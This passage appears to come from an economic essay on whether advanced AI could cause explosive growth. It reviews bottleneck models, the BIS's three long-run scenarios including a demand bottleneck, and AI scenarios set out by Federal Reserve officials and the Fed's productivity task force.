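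In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5 percent of research in other sectors. The result is a singularity within six years, meaning that growth becomes infinite in the model. Wynne and Derr use the term differently. The simulation is a scenario, not a forecast. The 5 percent is important because it means the result can hold even if AI can't yet run a biology laboratory and humans still do most research outside software.

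Trammell (2026), who co-wrote the survey, casts doubt on such short timetables in a later article, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell argues that nearly all models of this kind implausibly assume that research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once. A robot factory, for example, could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers joined the team, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before the next round can begin. Teams working at the same time may also make the same discovery, which adds nothing to progress.

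Research effort is useful only up to a limit that depends on how well people or machines can divide the work. The limit can rise, for example when faster chips shorten experiments or better software lets AI agents coordinate. If it rises as fast as the number of virtual researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology, growth explodes later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he points out that hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises. The simulation's six-year result depends on that rate, which nobody has measured.

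Commercial incentives could also slow the loop. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until someone makes a better one. If better ones arrive every few weeks, the profits may not cover the cost. In some growth models, this keeps innovation from speeding up even when machines can do all the research. The effect would be weaker if governments paid for the research, or if one company made most of the successive inventions and did not have to worry about rivals.

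### Tasks that only people can do

Economists who doubt that growth will explode mostly argue instead that production consists of many tasks, and that if machines cannot do some of them, those tasks will hold back everything else. A restaurant with a robot that cooks a thousand meals an hour will not serve many more customers if it still has only one waiter. This is a limit on supply, unlike the BIS's demand bottleneck.

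How much the remaining tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. An economy can do without any one task if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, every task is essential, however much of the others gets done.

Take an elasticity of 0.5, and suppose that machines can do all tasks except a tenth, measured by their share of costs. If people do the same amount of work on that tenth as before, while machines do x times as much of everything else, output is multiplied by

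1/(0.9/x + 0.1)

If machines do ten times as much, output rises to 5.3 times its old level. If they do a hundred times as much, it rises to 9.2 times. Even if they do infinitely more, output rises only tenfold, because the first term in the denominator falls to zero and the second stays at 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general formula for the limit, which is very sensitive to the elasticity. In this example, the limit would be 2.7 times today's output at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, and a thousand times at 0.75. The limit also rises if displaced workers move into the tasks that machines cannot do. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, all labour ends up in the last tenth of tasks, so people do ten times as much work there and the limit is a hundred times today's output.

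Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to AI. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by less than 20 percent with an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. These calculations leave out any effect on research.

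The history of computing suggests that computers do not easily replace other inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user's productivity has risen by nowhere near that much. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computers became cheaper.

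People have underestimated these bottlenecks before. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would let the American economy grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a review of the forecast by the think tank FAI, finds that from 2002 to 2024 growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. But computers in those years could do only a limited range of tasks, so their record is good evidence about partial automation but much weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly everything.

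Bottlenecks can also arise within research. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert a matrix (a standard calculation) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, models how much AI could speed up a field of research. In his model, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. A drug company with a highly capable AI chemist, for instance, still has to wait for clinical trial results.

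Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which AI gradually takes over tasks in both production and research. In their main case, machines improve relative to people at the rate of recent decades. Growth speeds up, but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate.

In the other case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. A model meant to explain why bottlenecks "tame" the growth explosion can therefore produce one if machines improve fast enough.

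Jones and Tonetti's numbers are also less solid than their theory. They estimated how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". Based on those estimates, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half the estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

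Even if the bottleneck argument is entirely correct and output has a limit, an economy could grow explosively before reaching it. If output rose tenfold in ten years and then stopped rising, it would have grown by 26 percent a year for a decade, and a central bank would have had to deal with that growth. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme path, Korinek and colleagues likewise get very fast growth from only partial automation. To rule out explosive growth, a sceptic also has to show that automation will be slow.

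### Whether people will keep the last tasks

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that machines may take over the remaining tasks too. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, reducing those tasks from a tenth of the total to a twentieth raises the limit on output from tenfold to twentyfold. If the remaining share halved every five years, the limit would double each time, allowing growth of about 15 percent a year. Growth could be very fast for a long time even if machines never took over the last task. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

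Bottlenecks give firms a reason to remove them. As other goods become abundant, wages rise for work that still needs people. Suppose a robot nurse costs $500,000 a year to run. Hospitals would not use one while human nurses earn $90,000, but they would if nurses' wages rose tenfold. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can do a job at all, however expensively, rising wages will eventually make them worth using, even if the machines never get cheaper.

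People may also invent new kinds of work, as they have after earlier waves of automation. Trammell and Korinek accept that this could delay full automation beyond what today's lists of tasks suggest. But they argue that it cannot delay it indefinitely, because humans have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and a machine that matched all of them could also do any new job.

The tasks most likely to survive automation are those that people want a human to do. Korinek's examples include sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. Better robots would not remove this preference. If such tasks are essential and nothing can replace them, Jones and Tonetti's model implies that growth will eventually fall to the rate at which people themselves improve, which they assume is 0.5 percent a year. But this is a weak objection to explosive growth in the next few decades, because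 a shortage of priests or footballers seems unlikely to slow the construction of data centres, robots and power stations.

Shortages of computers and robots could slow growth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect these machines to become the main bottleneck once AI can do all essential tasks. AI software can be copied almost instantly, but the hardware that runs it still has to be built. Growth would then depend on how quickly factories could produce more hardware and how much of their income people were willing to invest in it.

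## The three long-run scenarios of the Bank for International Settlements

*Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of the BIS's annual report, presents three long-run scenarios in a box about a page and a half long. Unlike most growth models of advanced AI, the scenarios do not assume that somebody will buy whatever the machines produce. They are based on a model built by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the BIS.

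Hernández de Cos counts three scenarios in his speech. The box also has a fourth, business as usual, in which the economy still depends on human labour and output keeps growing by 2 percent a year.

### How the model works

Production in the model consists of many tasks, and AI can take over a rising share of them. Households are either workers, who live on wages and spend most of what they earn, or capital owners, who spend less of each extra dollar. Firms pay for an innovation only if they expect the profits to cover its cost. Economists call this a free-entry condition, because new firms keep entering until one more innovation would only break even.

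Rungcharoenkitkul took standard estimates for trend productivity, for the markup of prices over costs, for how quickly new products replace old ones and for how long an innovation stays profitable. He matched workers' share of income and r* before the arrival of transformative AI to data and established estimates. He then varied how many tasks AI can take over and how much innovation depends on consumer demand, which produced these results:

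| Scenario | Output growth | Workers' share of income | r* | Medium-term inflation pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2 percent a year | Falls less than in the bottleneck, if at all | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Higher by a constant margin | Falls less than in the bottleneck, if at all | Rises | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises | Rises |
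| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2 percent | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then drops below its old level | Rises, then turns disinflationary |

Unlike the Dallas Fed's red line, these paths come from a model, and they also cover interest rates and inflation. Outsiders can check the reasoning but cannot reproduce the curves, because the box contains no equations or parameter values and the BIS lists the paper behind it as a "mimeo" (an unpublished manuscript).

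### The bounded productivity boost

In this scenario AI permanently raises trend growth by a constant margin, which the BIS does not specify. *AI and the global economy*, by Aldasoro and colleagues, puts the median estimate of AI's effect on total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) at about 0.5 percentage points a year. If growth rose from 2 to 2.5 percent and stayed there, the economy of 2060 would be about 18 percent larger than under business as usual. Permanence is the most demanding part of the scenario, however, and the median estimate does not imply that the gain would last that long.

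Faster productivity growth makes investment more profitable, so r* rises. Inflation pressure also rises, even though higher productivity lowers costs, because households who expect to be richer start spending before the extra output exists. If the central bank leaves its interest rate unchanged, the rate will be below r* and the economy will overheat. Aldasoro and colleagues add that this effect could weaken or even reverse if productivity grows faster than people expected, or if workers who fear for their jobs save more.

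The BIS gives the direction of inflation pressure but no path for inflation. A central bank that recognised the rise in r* and raised its own rate to match could keep inflation on target.

### The transformative AI scenario

In this scenario, AI improves itself, and the feedback loop between technology and research drives growth. The BIS writes that output growth "expands exponentially" while workers' share of income falls towards zero. Read literally, this means the growth rate doubles at regular intervals, from 2 percent to 4 to 8. Output would become enormous but stay finite, unlike in models with a mathematical singularity, where it reaches infinity on a particular date. The BIS may not have meant the phrase that precisely.

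The published chart shows only the beginning of explosive growth, because its growth axis stops at 5 percent a year. The axis for the natural rate of interest (r*) in 2040 runs from 0 to 2 percent, while Rachel's model estimates that r* was about 5 percent in the 1970s. In 2040, policymakers in the transformative scenario would therefore not yet face a natural rate outside their institutions' experience.

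The BIS calls this scenario "a possibility rather than a present reality". It bases this judgment on Trammell and Korinek's view that people still do essential work that machines cannot easily take over.

### The demand bottleneck

The demand bottleneck is the BIS's main addition to the debate. It starts like the other two scenarios, with AI taking over tasks, productivity rising and growth climbing above 2 percent. But income moves from workers, who would have spent it on goods and services, into further investment in AI. Firms see their capacity to produce growing faster than their customers' ability to pay. Eventually they no longer expect the next round of automation to bring in enough sales to cover its cost, so they stop investing in it. Growth then falls below what it would have been without AI.

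In this scenario, workers' share of income lies between those in the other two, but long-run growth ends up lowest of all, although Hernández de Cos describes the scenario as "somewhere in between." If growth rose to 3 percent for 15 years and then fell permanently to 1.5 percent, the economy would first get about 16 percent ahead of business as usual, then lose that lead over the next 30 years.

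r* rises while the gains in productivity dominate, then falls below its old level as demand weakens. Inflation pressure follows the same course. In the early years, therefore, growth, r* and inflation pressure all rise, just as they do in the other AI scenarios, and a central bank could not tell from them which path it was on.

There is little evidence so far that the process has begun. Aldasoro and colleagues report that between late 2023 and late 2025, American employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in sectors highly exposed to AI than in others. Unemployment also rose by 0.75 points in countries well prepared for AI and stayed flat in the rest. Other differences between the sectors and countries could explain these correlations. The BIS says that AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale.

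### The three conditions

According to the BIS, the outcome for r* depends on how much AI profits and innovation rely on consumer demand, how quickly competition erodes AI firms' margins, and how fast AI products and infrastructure become obsolete. It does not explain in which direction each of these works. A simplified version of the free-entry condition, which is not the BIS's own equation, helps to show why they matter:

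V = mS/(r + x + s)

V is the value of an innovation to the firm that develops it. S is the innovation's sales in the first year, m is the profit margin, and r is the real interest rate. Sales fall at yearly rates of x as newer products replace it and s as its whole market shrinks. The firm goes ahead if V exceeds the cost of development.

If a product has first-year sales of $100 million, a margin of 30 percent and obsolescence of 16 percent a year, in a stable market with an interest rate of 4 percent, it is worth $150 million. A firm would therefore spend $120 million to develop it. If the market starts shrinking by 10 percent a year, the value drops to $100 million and the firm abandons the project. The same happens if the margin falls to 20 percent or obsolescence rises to 26 percent.

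How fast the market shrinks depends on who the customers are. If wages collapsed, a company that sells AI tutoring to families would soon notice, while one that sells chip-design software to other AI companies might not notice for years.

Competition lowers margins, which reduces the reward for innovation, but it also lowers prices, which lets workers buy more with their wages. Firms that hope to dominate a market may also invest more than their likely sales justify. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the AI boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, firms commit too much capital, and the boom becomes prone to a disruptive end. In such a race, weak consumer demand might not stop investment until late, and investment could then stop abruptly.

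Rapid obsolescence also has ambiguous effects. Chips that last only a few years are a worse investment, but their owners have to keep replacing them, which adds to demand. If 15 percent of equipment wears out each year, maintaining $1 trillion of it takes $150 billion of spending a year.

### Whether owners' spending could replace workers' spending

A falling share of income does not have to make workers poorer. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall when machines take over all production, even though workers' share of income would plummet. In an economy with an output of 100, for example, workers might earn 60 and spend all of it. If output doubles while their share halves to 30 percent, they still earn 60. But for all the output to be sold, other buyers, who used to purchase 40, now have to purchase 140.

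In the BIS's transformative scenario, workers' share of income falls even further than in the bottleneck scenario, yet demand never runs short. Lost wages alone therefore cannot cause the bottleneck. The main difference between the scenarios seems to be how much the BIS assumes innovation depends on consumers, and it offers no evidence about which assumption is right.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, describe a case in which capital owners do not spend enough. The BIS cites their work alongside its scenarios. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners also value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Let J be the share of tasks that machines perform, which in this model is also owners' share of income, and let Y be output. Since workers spend exactly what they earn, the rest of output has to equal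 what owners spend:

JY = owners' consumption + investment

If the central bank holds the real interest rate constant, this spending does not change when automation increases, so JY stays constant. A rise in J therefore reduces Y in proportion. In the numerical example, J rises from 40 to 43 percent. The economy could produce 10 percent more at full employment, but output falls by 7 percent because demand is too low.

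The slump depends on the central bank holding its interest rate constant. If the bank instead keeps the economy at full employment, the same increase in automation produces a boom. r* rises at first because firms invest heavily, then falls below its starting point because workers' consumption is weak, much as in the BIS's bottleneck scenario. r* might fall too far for the central bank to follow, since it cannot cut its nominal interest rate much below zero. With inflation at 2 percent, however, it can push the real rate down to about minus 2 percent, and the BIS's chart shows no negative r* in 2040.

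Fornaro and Wolf also find another source of inflation. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall at first if everyone is to stay employed. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so prices have to rise instead. A central bank could then face high inflation and a weak labour market at the same time, even with productivity growing quickly. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump, and acknowledge that the prospect of faster innovation could prevent one by raising owners' spending.

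This result suggests that, as long as central banks could keep the real interest rate at r*, the BIS's bottleneck would be slow growth in potential output rather than a thirty-year recession. Potential output would grow slowly because firms would see too little reward for innovation. Lower interest rates would make innovation more attractive, since a lower r raises V in the formula above, but in the BIS's simulation this is evidently not enough to keep growth at 2 percent.

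### Whether investment could take over

In the earlier example, the economy's output doubled to 200. If owners had previously consumed 20 and invested 20, and their consumption then doubled to 40, they would have to invest 100, or half of all output, for everything to be sold. Trammell and Korinek's self-copying machines can grow by 20 percent a year when half of output goes into new machines. So if owners were willing to invest this much, the economy would avoid a bottleneck and move towards explosive growth.

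The BIS replies that firms will not keep building capacity unless they expect someone to buy what it produces. This is convincing for a maker of consumer goods but less so for firms that use the machines' output themselves. An AI company that builds data centres to run its own research does not need outside buyers for that output, at least while its investors keep funding it.

The BIS reports that in the current boom, the largest technology companies' AI spending commitments are growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow, and that some are borrowing to pay for them. It treats this as a weakness, because disappointing returns could cut off their funding.

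*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (October 2026) raises the opposite worry, that there might be too little saving to pay for the investment. Workers' savings help finance the early stages of automation, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can undermine its own funding. This danger passes at "breakaway", the point at which savings from capital and AI income cover all the investment needed. An economy is unlikely to have this problem and a demand bottleneck at once, because if owners save so much that consumer goods go unsold, there is plenty of money to invest.

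### Whether government transfers could fill the gap

Governments could also tax some of the income that owners would not spend and give it to people who would. The BIS does not discuss this in its box, but elsewhere in the chapter it recommends investment in skills and a competition policy that spreads the gains from AI widely. It also warns that many governments have little room to spend. Advanced economies' deficits before interest payments, adjusted for the business cycle, have averaged 1.9 percent of GDP since 2022, up from 1.1 percent over the previous two decades.

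This is a real constraint today, but it would matter less in an economy that AI had made much richer. Governments would face the harder task of taxing capital, since taxes on wages would bring in a shrinking share of national income. Heavy taxes on profits could discourage innovation. In the formula, transfers would raise S, but the taxes that fund them would lower the margin a firm keeps, so the net effect would depend on the design of the tax. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which support workers' income while holding down firms' costs and therefore inflation.

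Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), whom the BIS cites for a "similar" effect of automation on demand, appear more pessimistic. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, they conclude that a universal basic income would not solve the problem. Their argument starts from a firm deciding whether to replace a worker. Suppose the worker earns $100 and AI does the job for $30, which saves the firm $70. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales (0.5 × 0.7 × $100). If the industry has ten firms of equal size, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of the loss and its rivals bear the rest.

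Each task is harder to automate than the last, and firms stop when the extra difficulty cancels the gain. A firm acting alone counts a gain of $66.50 from automating the first task, but the ten firms together gain only $35, so each automates almost twice as much as is best for the industry. A basic income helps households but does not change a firm's incentive to automate, because replacing a worker still saves the firm just as much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the harm each firm does to its rivals.

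In their account, firms automate too much even though demand is falling, which is almost the reverse of the BIS's bottleneck, where falling demand leads firms to stop automating. Both could happen in turn, since firms can save money on every worker they replace with an existing AI system, but inventing a better system is profitable only if the market is large enough. The finding about basic income concerns excessive automation, so it is not evidence that transfers would fail to sustain the spending on which innovation depends in the BIS's scenario.

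The size of the transfers needed would depend on who lost their jobs. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, considers the possibility that AI mainly displaces highly paid, experienced workers. These mid-career professionals have the largest mortgages and spend the most, so ordinary unemployment benefits would cover only a small part of their spending.

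In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas works through several models and concludes that the conditions for a shrinking economy are probably too extreme to hold in practice. He thinks lost wages could still push AI-driven growth towards the lower end of current forecasts, and that governments have the tools to respond. Such a temporary drag seems quite plausible. The BIS's long-run result requires much stronger conditions, because owners, investors and governments would all have to leave the gap unfilled for decades.

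### Probabilities, dates and catastrophe

The BIS does not give a probability for any of its scenarios or say whether it considers the bottleneck more likely than explosive growth. Instead, it advises central banks to adopt strategies that are "robust across a wide range of scenarios".

The BIS also does not predict when transformative AI will arrive. The curves run to 2060, so the simulation must include some timetable for automation, but the BIS does not state or defend one. If AI took over tasks twice as fast as in the model, the values for r* in 2040 could be very different.

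The chapter covers several dangers from AI, including cyber attacks and a collapse of the investment boom, but does not mention a loss of control over AI or human extinction. The model could not represent extinction because it includes workers and capital owners throughout.

Rungcharoenkitkul does consider the "damp squib" that Reid found missing from the Dallas Fed's chart, though only as a risk for the next few years. A separate model of competing AI investors includes a case in which AI turns out to be half as productive as hoped and some of the financing unravels. If enough money had already been committed, the AI industry as a whole would then earn less than it had spent on investment and debt.

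## What central bankers' speeches and conferences include and leave out

The BIS is free to model any scenario because it doesn't set any country's interest rate. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the committee that sets American rates, also presented AI scenarios at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. They come from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, who have begun using simplified models to study how AI might affect the economy. The Board published the speech as *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026), and the BIS republished it ten days later.

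### Warsh's three scenarios

In the first scenario, AI raises productivity, and workers and the owners of capital share the gains. Output grows persistently faster than its long-run average, and the country stays close to full employment. In the second, growth is also above average, but AI replaces some workers instead of making them more productive. They cannot easily move into other jobs, so unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, AI disappoints after years of heavy investment and rising share prices. Investors lower their expectations, shares fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. The economy eventually recovers, but the productivity gains never come (Stan, 2026, *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*).

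Warsh's second scenario starts much like the BIS's demand bottleneck, but growth stays above average, whereas in the bottleneck it eventually falls below its old rate. His third is the "damp squib" that Reid found missing from the Dallas Fed's chart. All three scenarios are qualitative. Warsh says growth is "above" its long-run average, but not by how much or for how long.

The second scenario would be awkward for a central bank. Fast growth usually suggests an overheating economy that needs higher interest rates. But if potential output grew by 4 percent in a year and actual output by 3 percent, which is fast by American standards, the output gap would still fall by about a point, and that would be a reason to lower rates. How much this helped would depend on why people were out of work. Cheaper borrowing helps a builder who has no customers but does little for a translator whose occupation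 has been automated.

Warsh did not comment on interest rates or mention inflation. According to Rugaber, many of Warsh's colleagues blame data-centre construction for faster price rises, because it has sharply raised demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. None of the three scenarios describes a boom in which AI investment raises prices before it raises productivity, although that is close to how those colleagues see the present. Three days earlier Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, had said that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates even if inflation falls.

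Warsh called the scenarios illustrations, not forecasts. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the staff could have drawn many other outcomes, probably including the one that will prove most accurate. Readers therefore can't average the three scenarios into a forecast, and the absence of explosive growth doesn't mean that the Fed's staff have examined it and ruled it out.

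### Faster ideas without an explosion

Warsh described the mechanism that growth theorists think could cause explosive growth. AI might produce ideas itself, whereas people had to think of the decades of inventions that followed from electricity and the internal combustion engine. Warsh said AI could "supercharge idea generation" and seems to be changing both the method and the speed of innovation.

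He also said this would matter because American research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by an even larger factor, according to estimates from the speech reported in EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026). This is the problem of ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, who measured it with his co-authors, spoke on a panel later that morning.

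Yet Warsh's conclusion was much milder than an explosion. If AI broadens the generation of ideas, he said, growth could stay substantially above its long-run average. That is a higher growth rate, not one that keeps rising, and the difference comes down to what happens to research effort. Take a φ of −2, the estimate for the whole economy, at which technology grows a third as fast as research effort in the long run:

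- If AI multiplied research effort by ten once and for all, technology would advance quickly for a while and then slow to its old pace. It would end up about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been (the cube root of 10), which is a level effect.
- If AI allowed research effort to grow by 9 percent a year instead of 6, technology would grow by 3 percent a year instead of 2 for as long as that continued. This is the case that best fits Warsh's description.
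- If better technology made research effort itself grow faster and faster, and the feedback were strong enough, growth would accelerate.

Warsh did not go on to the third case. He had some reason to be cautious, since productivity growth has been reasonably strong in recent quarters but, in words Inquisitr quotes, "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside". That is a fair reading of the data, but it can't show which of the three cases the economy is heading for, because all of them could start with a few good years.

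Warsh came closest to discussing a catastrophe when he warned about sabotage. He said that AI gives power to everyone, "including bad actors", and that the Fed is thinking especially about weak points in critical infrastructure. A successful attack on payment systems or the electricity grid could do great economic damage, but none of the three scenarios includes one, and it is a different danger from losing control of AI. Warsh's remark that "humans must be the deciders" touches on control, but only as a statement of principle. He did not discuss what would happen to the economy if humans stopped deciding.

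### Paulson's high scenario

In a March speech at the San Francisco Fed, Philadelphia Fed president Anna Paulson (2026) noted that American productivity had grown by an average of 2.6 percent a year for the past couple of years, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. She set out three scenarios for how this could continue and matched each to a long-run value of the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Fed controls. Paulson's "R*" for this rate includes inflation, so the last column of the table subtracts the Fed's 2 percent target to give the inflation-adjusted r*.

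| Scenario | Long-run productivity growth | Long-run federal funds rate | r* after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: recent gains were mostly adjustments after the pandemic | 1 to 1.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Medium: AI brings a surge for three to five years, which then fades | About 2.25 percent | 3.1 percent | 1.1 percent |
| High: AI is "truly transformative" | "Noticeably higher" than 2.25 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.5 percent |

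Paulson gives no growth rate for the high scenario, but her other figures allow a rough guess. Between the low and medium scenarios, productivity growth rises by 0.75 to 1.25 points and the interest rate by 0.6 points. If the same relationship held for the next 0.4-point rise in the interest rate, productivity would grow by about 2.8 to 3.1 percent a year in the high scenario. After 50 years at 3 percent, output per hour would be about 44 percent higher than at 2.25 percent. Sustaining 3 percent growth for that long would be remarkable by the standards of the past 150 years, but it is nowhere near explosive growth. "Transformative" in Paulson's speech means roughly what the BIS calls a bounded productivity boost.

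The 3.5 percent figure also shows how a high scenario can exclude extremes without anyone deciding to. Paulson took it from the Summary of Economic Projections, where it was the top of the "central tendency", the range of members' answers after the Fed drops the three highest and the three lowest. So her most optimistic scenario uses an interest rate that at least one committee member already considered normal.

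Paulson uses the same range to measure disagreement. The gap between the top and bottom of the committee's central tendency has averaged 0.7 percentage points since 2023, double its width before the pandemic. Private forecasters' estimates of the long-run rate have not spread out similarly, although the same forecasters disagree much more about productivity growth over the next ten years. Their agreement on interest rates surprised Paulson, who suspects that markets may be too confident that productivity growth will stay near its current level. She acknowledges that there may be other explanations, such as institutional reasons for forecasters to stay close to one another. Her measures of private opinion leave out the highest and lowest answers, so they would not show whether a few forecasters expected explosive growth.

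Paulson declined to say which scenario was most likely ("I don't know — and I'm not sure anyone does") and expects it to take years to tell them apart. For the meantime, she draws on the late 1990s, when the Fed under Alan Greenspan kept expecting fast growth to cause inflation but held rates steady, and turned out to be right to wait. It could wait because inflation was already at 2 percent and the public trusted the Fed to keep it there. In March 2026 inflation was 2.8 percent and had been above target for years, so Paulson would be quicker to suspect overheating. Her advice is sensible when the question is whether growth will be 1.5 or 3 percent. But it depends on a central bank having several years to learn which path it is on, and in an accelerating economy the path would keep changing while officials studied it.

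### Barr's jobless boom and Daly's attention to business

Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's Board of Governors, came closer to describing an extreme scenario. In February he presented three scenarios for AI and the labour market to the New York Association for Business Economics, according to *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* (Gioino, 2026). In the most drastic, a "jobless boom", AI's abilities grow exponentially and leave a large part of the population "essentially unemployable". In the other two, AI is useful to varying degrees. Barr thought AI might well help jobseekers and strengthen the economy.

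The jobless boom goes well beyond Warsh's second scenario, in which AI displaces some workers and others keep their jobs. If so many people were unemployable because machines could do nearly all their work, growth could become much faster, as it does in Trammell and Korinek's models of full automation. Barr was speaking about jobs, so he discussed the transformative scenario in terms of unemployment, and a listener could have missed that the same assumptions might imply explosive growth. But AI could also ruin the job prospects of millions of office workers without causing explosive growth, if a few essential tasks still held back output.

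Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, gave a speech to business leaders in San Jose on the same day Barr spoke, titled *The AI Moment? Possibilities, Productivity, and Policy* (2026). In November she chaired the part of Warsh's conference about what happens inside firms that adopt AI. Her four guests were the chief economist of the jobs website Indeed and the heads of a robotics company, a maker of packaging machinery and the healthcare provider Providence. People like these can tell a central bank a lot about how quickly AI is spreading through ordinary businesses, but very little about whether it could automate research.

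### The task force behind the conference

Warsh's conference was meant to inform the Fed's Productivity and Jobs Task Force. Warsh announced the task force on 17 June, less than a month after he became chair, along with four others, on communication, the Fed's balance sheet, economic data and inflation. He asked all five to start from first principles and question how the Fed works, according to *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026), a commentary from the French economic research institute OFCE. The communication group is reviewing the Summary of Economic Projections, so the Fed could change the table in which members now enter a single long-run growth rate.

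Three people lead the productivity group, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026):

- Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies
- Charles Jones, the Stanford growth economist whose work with Tonetti explains how bottlenecks could restrain an explosion, and who is on leave at Anthropic
- Asha Sharma, an executive vice president of Microsoft and head of its Xbox business

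All three therefore have ties to companies that stand to profit from AI. The Fed wants the group to judge how fast and how far AI will change the economy, and its conclusions could affect those companies. If the Fed concluded that AI was quickly raising potential output, it would have a reason to keep interest rates lower for now, which would make data centres cheaper to finance. Warnings about disappointing returns could frighten investors. None of the three leaders represents workers, although the group's subject includes jobs.

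These are reasons to read the group's findings carefully, not evidence that the findings will be biased. People inside AI companies see new capabilities before the public does, and outside economists find the pace of automated research hardest to measure. The leaders' employers are also an unreliable guide to their opinions. Jones and Tonetti's main simulation has growth rising only slightly over the next half-century, a result unlikely to help an AI company sell shares. The leaders also have no vote on interest rates. The task forces work independently, with support from Fed staff, and report to the FOMC, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026). Business people and professors dominate the other groups as well, according to Halaschak's *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* (2026).

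The November agenda suggests that the group is mainly studying AI adoption. Warsh chaired the first panel, on the pace and scope of AI use, with the heads of a cybersecurity company and two payments companies. The second panel, on how AI will reshape the economy, featured Bloom, the presidents of Stanford University and the Brookings Institution, and a computing dean from MIT. Daly's panel followed, and Andreessen closed the day in conversation with Warsh and Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary. Jones, a leading expert on the theory of explosive growth, was not listed as a speaker.

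Economists at the conference told Warsh that firms, not the technology, set the pace of AI adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). They described the use of AI as "wide but shallow", with many firms using it but few using it for much. They also warned that office workers might suffer something like the "China shock", the rapid loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. Slow adoption is a good argument against a sudden jump in productivity across the whole economy, but a weaker one against acceleration that begins in research, because an AI company can automate its own laboratory without waiting for other industries to change how they work.

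Warsh had given the group other questions in August, at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole. According to the Federal Reserve's text of that speech, he asked how much of the gain from AI will go to the owners of scarce assets, such as AI laboratories, chipmakers and energy producers, and how much will eventually reach other businesses and consumers. He also asked what will happen to the price of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to charge for their services. If older models become almost free while customers pay more and more for the best ones, the gains could stay with a few companies for longer.

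The group has not yet published recommendations. The Fed gave no date for the findings when it announced the conference, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026).

### Two days on transformative AI in London

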